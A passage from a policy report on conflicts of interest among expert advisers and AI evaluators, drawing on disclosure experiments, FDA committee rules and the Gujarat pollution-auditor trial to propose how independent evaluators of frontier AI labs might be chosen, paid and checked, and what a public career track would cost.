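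### An experiment on disclosure

Disclosure loses less expertise because nobody has to leave. It relies on the person receiving the advice to adjust for the adviser's interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people adjust well enough.

Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. They earned more if they were accurate. Before they guessed, an adviser who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, but others earned more if it was too high. In half of the pairs with a conflict of interest, both people knew about it, while in the rest only the adviser knew.

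| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Rises with the guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Rises with the guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advice by $4.00. People trusted the advice less, guessing $6.02 below it instead of $3.35, but the additional $2.67 offset only two-thirds of the extra exaggeration. People who knew about the conflict earned less than those who did not, and their advisers earned more.

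The researchers suggested that some advisers exaggerated further because they expected the other person to discount what they said. Others may have felt that giving fair warning entitled them to be less honest, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both explanations.

Other researchers have not always found the same effect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) ran an experiment, reported in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, in which deceptive advice and mistrust were as common with disclosure as without it. Advisers did not think disclosure made deception more acceptable. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins but let advisers build a reputation. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when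 advisers compete for clients.

Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A lab researcher who owns shares and says a model is safe will usually believe it. A listener looking for a liar won't find one, and may conclude that the shares don't matter.

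In the coin experiment, everyone who knew about the conflict also knew that the adviser wanted a high guess. The direction of a lab employee's bias is often unclear, so disclosing their shares may help a legislator even less.

But disclosure has another use that these experiments did not test. The EU's declarations go first to the Commission, which can use them to decide who joins the panel or votes on a particular question. Journalists and rival experts can also read them. An ethics official can keep an OpenAI shareholder out of a decision about OpenAI without estimating how much the shareholding biases their advice.

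The FDA's experience suggests that the wording of a disclosure form affects what experts disclose. In 2002 the agency started requiring committee members at meetings on specific drugs to disclose the type and approximate value of each conflict, and whether it involved the drug's maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that nearly everyone complied. But the new rules did not require the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that included it fell from 54% to 1%. The rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed.

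Disclosure can also miss ties that run through another organisation. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) noted in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA had paid less attention to committee members active in advocacy groups that took drug companies' money. An AI expert at a non-profit funded by lab employees is in a similar position, and may not know who all the donors are.

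Disclosure alone seems unlikely to deter many experts from serving. When the FDA surveyed its committee members, more than three-quarters supported disclosing more than the agency then required in each of six financial categories. But these members had already agreed to serve, and someone with several million dollars of private stock might care more about privacy.

### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

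In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent technical institutions then measured the same pollutants again at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures matched the repeat measurements.

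Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when about 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the fund paid them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the new terms, not from selecting more honest auditors. This is unusually strong evidence, because most studies of conflicts of interest can't separate the effect of a tie from differences between the people who have ties and those who don't.

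The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had good reason to respond, because the regulator could impose expensive penalties and even close a plant.

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that adopted only central payment might get much less than an 80% reduction in false reports.

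### Evaluators inside the labs

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and could see much more than outside testers who receive a finished model shortly before release. For example, they might learn about failures during training or tests that the company decided not to publish.

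Better access does not make an evaluator independent. If Anthropic chose its own evaluators, paid them and could end the arrangement, it would have the same power over them that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors. Refusing a lab's cash, as METR does, removes the payment but not the lab's power to withdraw access. A version of the Gujarat system for frontier labs might look like this:

| Feature | Pollution auditors in the trial | Possible equivalent for a frontier lab |
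|---|---|---|
| Selection | Random assignment | A public body assigns evaluators from an approved list and rotates them |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | Every lab pays into a fund, which pays the same whatever the evaluator finds |
| Checking | A second team measures again at randomly chosen plants | A second team repeats randomly chosen tests on a saved copy of the same model |
| Results | Reports go to the regulator | Reports go to a regulator, with a public version that omits trade secrets |

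Repeat checks would be harder in AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar figures, but two teams testing the same model can get very different results because one tries harder or uses better methods. If the second team finds a danger that the first missed, the first may have been lenient or less skilled. Over many tests, though, a pattern of missing dangers at one company would be some evidence of leniency.

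The trial included more than 230 plants under the new system, so an auditor could not easily predict or influence the next assignment. There are only a handful of frontier labs and few organisations that can test their models, so an AI evaluator would probably deal with every lab within a few years. The evaluator might also want a job at one of them.

Bank regulation has a rule for that last problem. American regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, and senior examiners generally may not work for a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave the government. A similar rule for embedded evaluators would be easy to write but would discourage some of the best candidates. Evaluators would also need to sell any shares in the lab they examine, and probably shares in its competitors.

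Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to AP, it too includes an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so even a truthful auditor could not rely on a regulator to act on a bad report. In Gujarat, by contrast, the plants cleaned up under the threat of penalties.

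The accord's mix of an external auditor and a board committee resembles the system for company accounts. A listed American company pays its own financial auditor, but board members who are independent of management must choose the auditor. The law limits the other services the auditor can sell the company and requires a new lead audit partner every five years. A separate body inspects auditors' work. This system is weaker than random assignment and central payment, because the company is still the customer, but it would be much better than letting the executive in charge of a model choose who checks it.

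State legislation on AI audits, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, raises the same issues. AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by auditors. A public register could help remove dishonest auditors, but would not by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient registered auditor.

Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator sacrifices less expertise than excluding people with ties, because people who have worked for a lab can still take part. But it would put the labs' confidential information at risk. An evaluator who is reassigned from OpenAI to Anthropic after a year will know a great deal about both, and the labs may respond by showing evaluators less. Long confidentiality agreements and separate teams for each lab would reduce this risk, but separate teams need more people.

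### The price of a public career track

A government could also pay enough to train and keep its own experts. Suppose the United States wanted 200 permanent specialists to test frontier models. At $200,000 each, slightly more than the top of the main civil service scale, they would cost $40 million a year in salaries. At $460,000 each, roughly what Anthropic spends per worker before stock, they would cost $92 million. Adding OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million per person would raise the total to about $390 million.

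Even the highest figure is less than 25% of what Anthropic spent on its staff in one quarter of 2026. The government probably would not have to match the stock awards, since UK AISI has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for far less. Congress could let CAISI pay more than the ordinary civil service scale, as it already does for several financial regulators so that they can compete for staff with the industry they supervise.

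Besides salaries, the agency would have to provide specialists with computing power, secure offices and regular access to unreleased models, or their skills would soon be out of date. New graduates would take years to become good at the work, and meanwhile the agency would depend on people from the labs to train them. Some would leave for a lab as soon as they were experienced enough. Higher pay would reduce the number who leave, and requiring specialists to sell their AI shares when they join would be much more reasonable at $460,000 a year than at $200,000.
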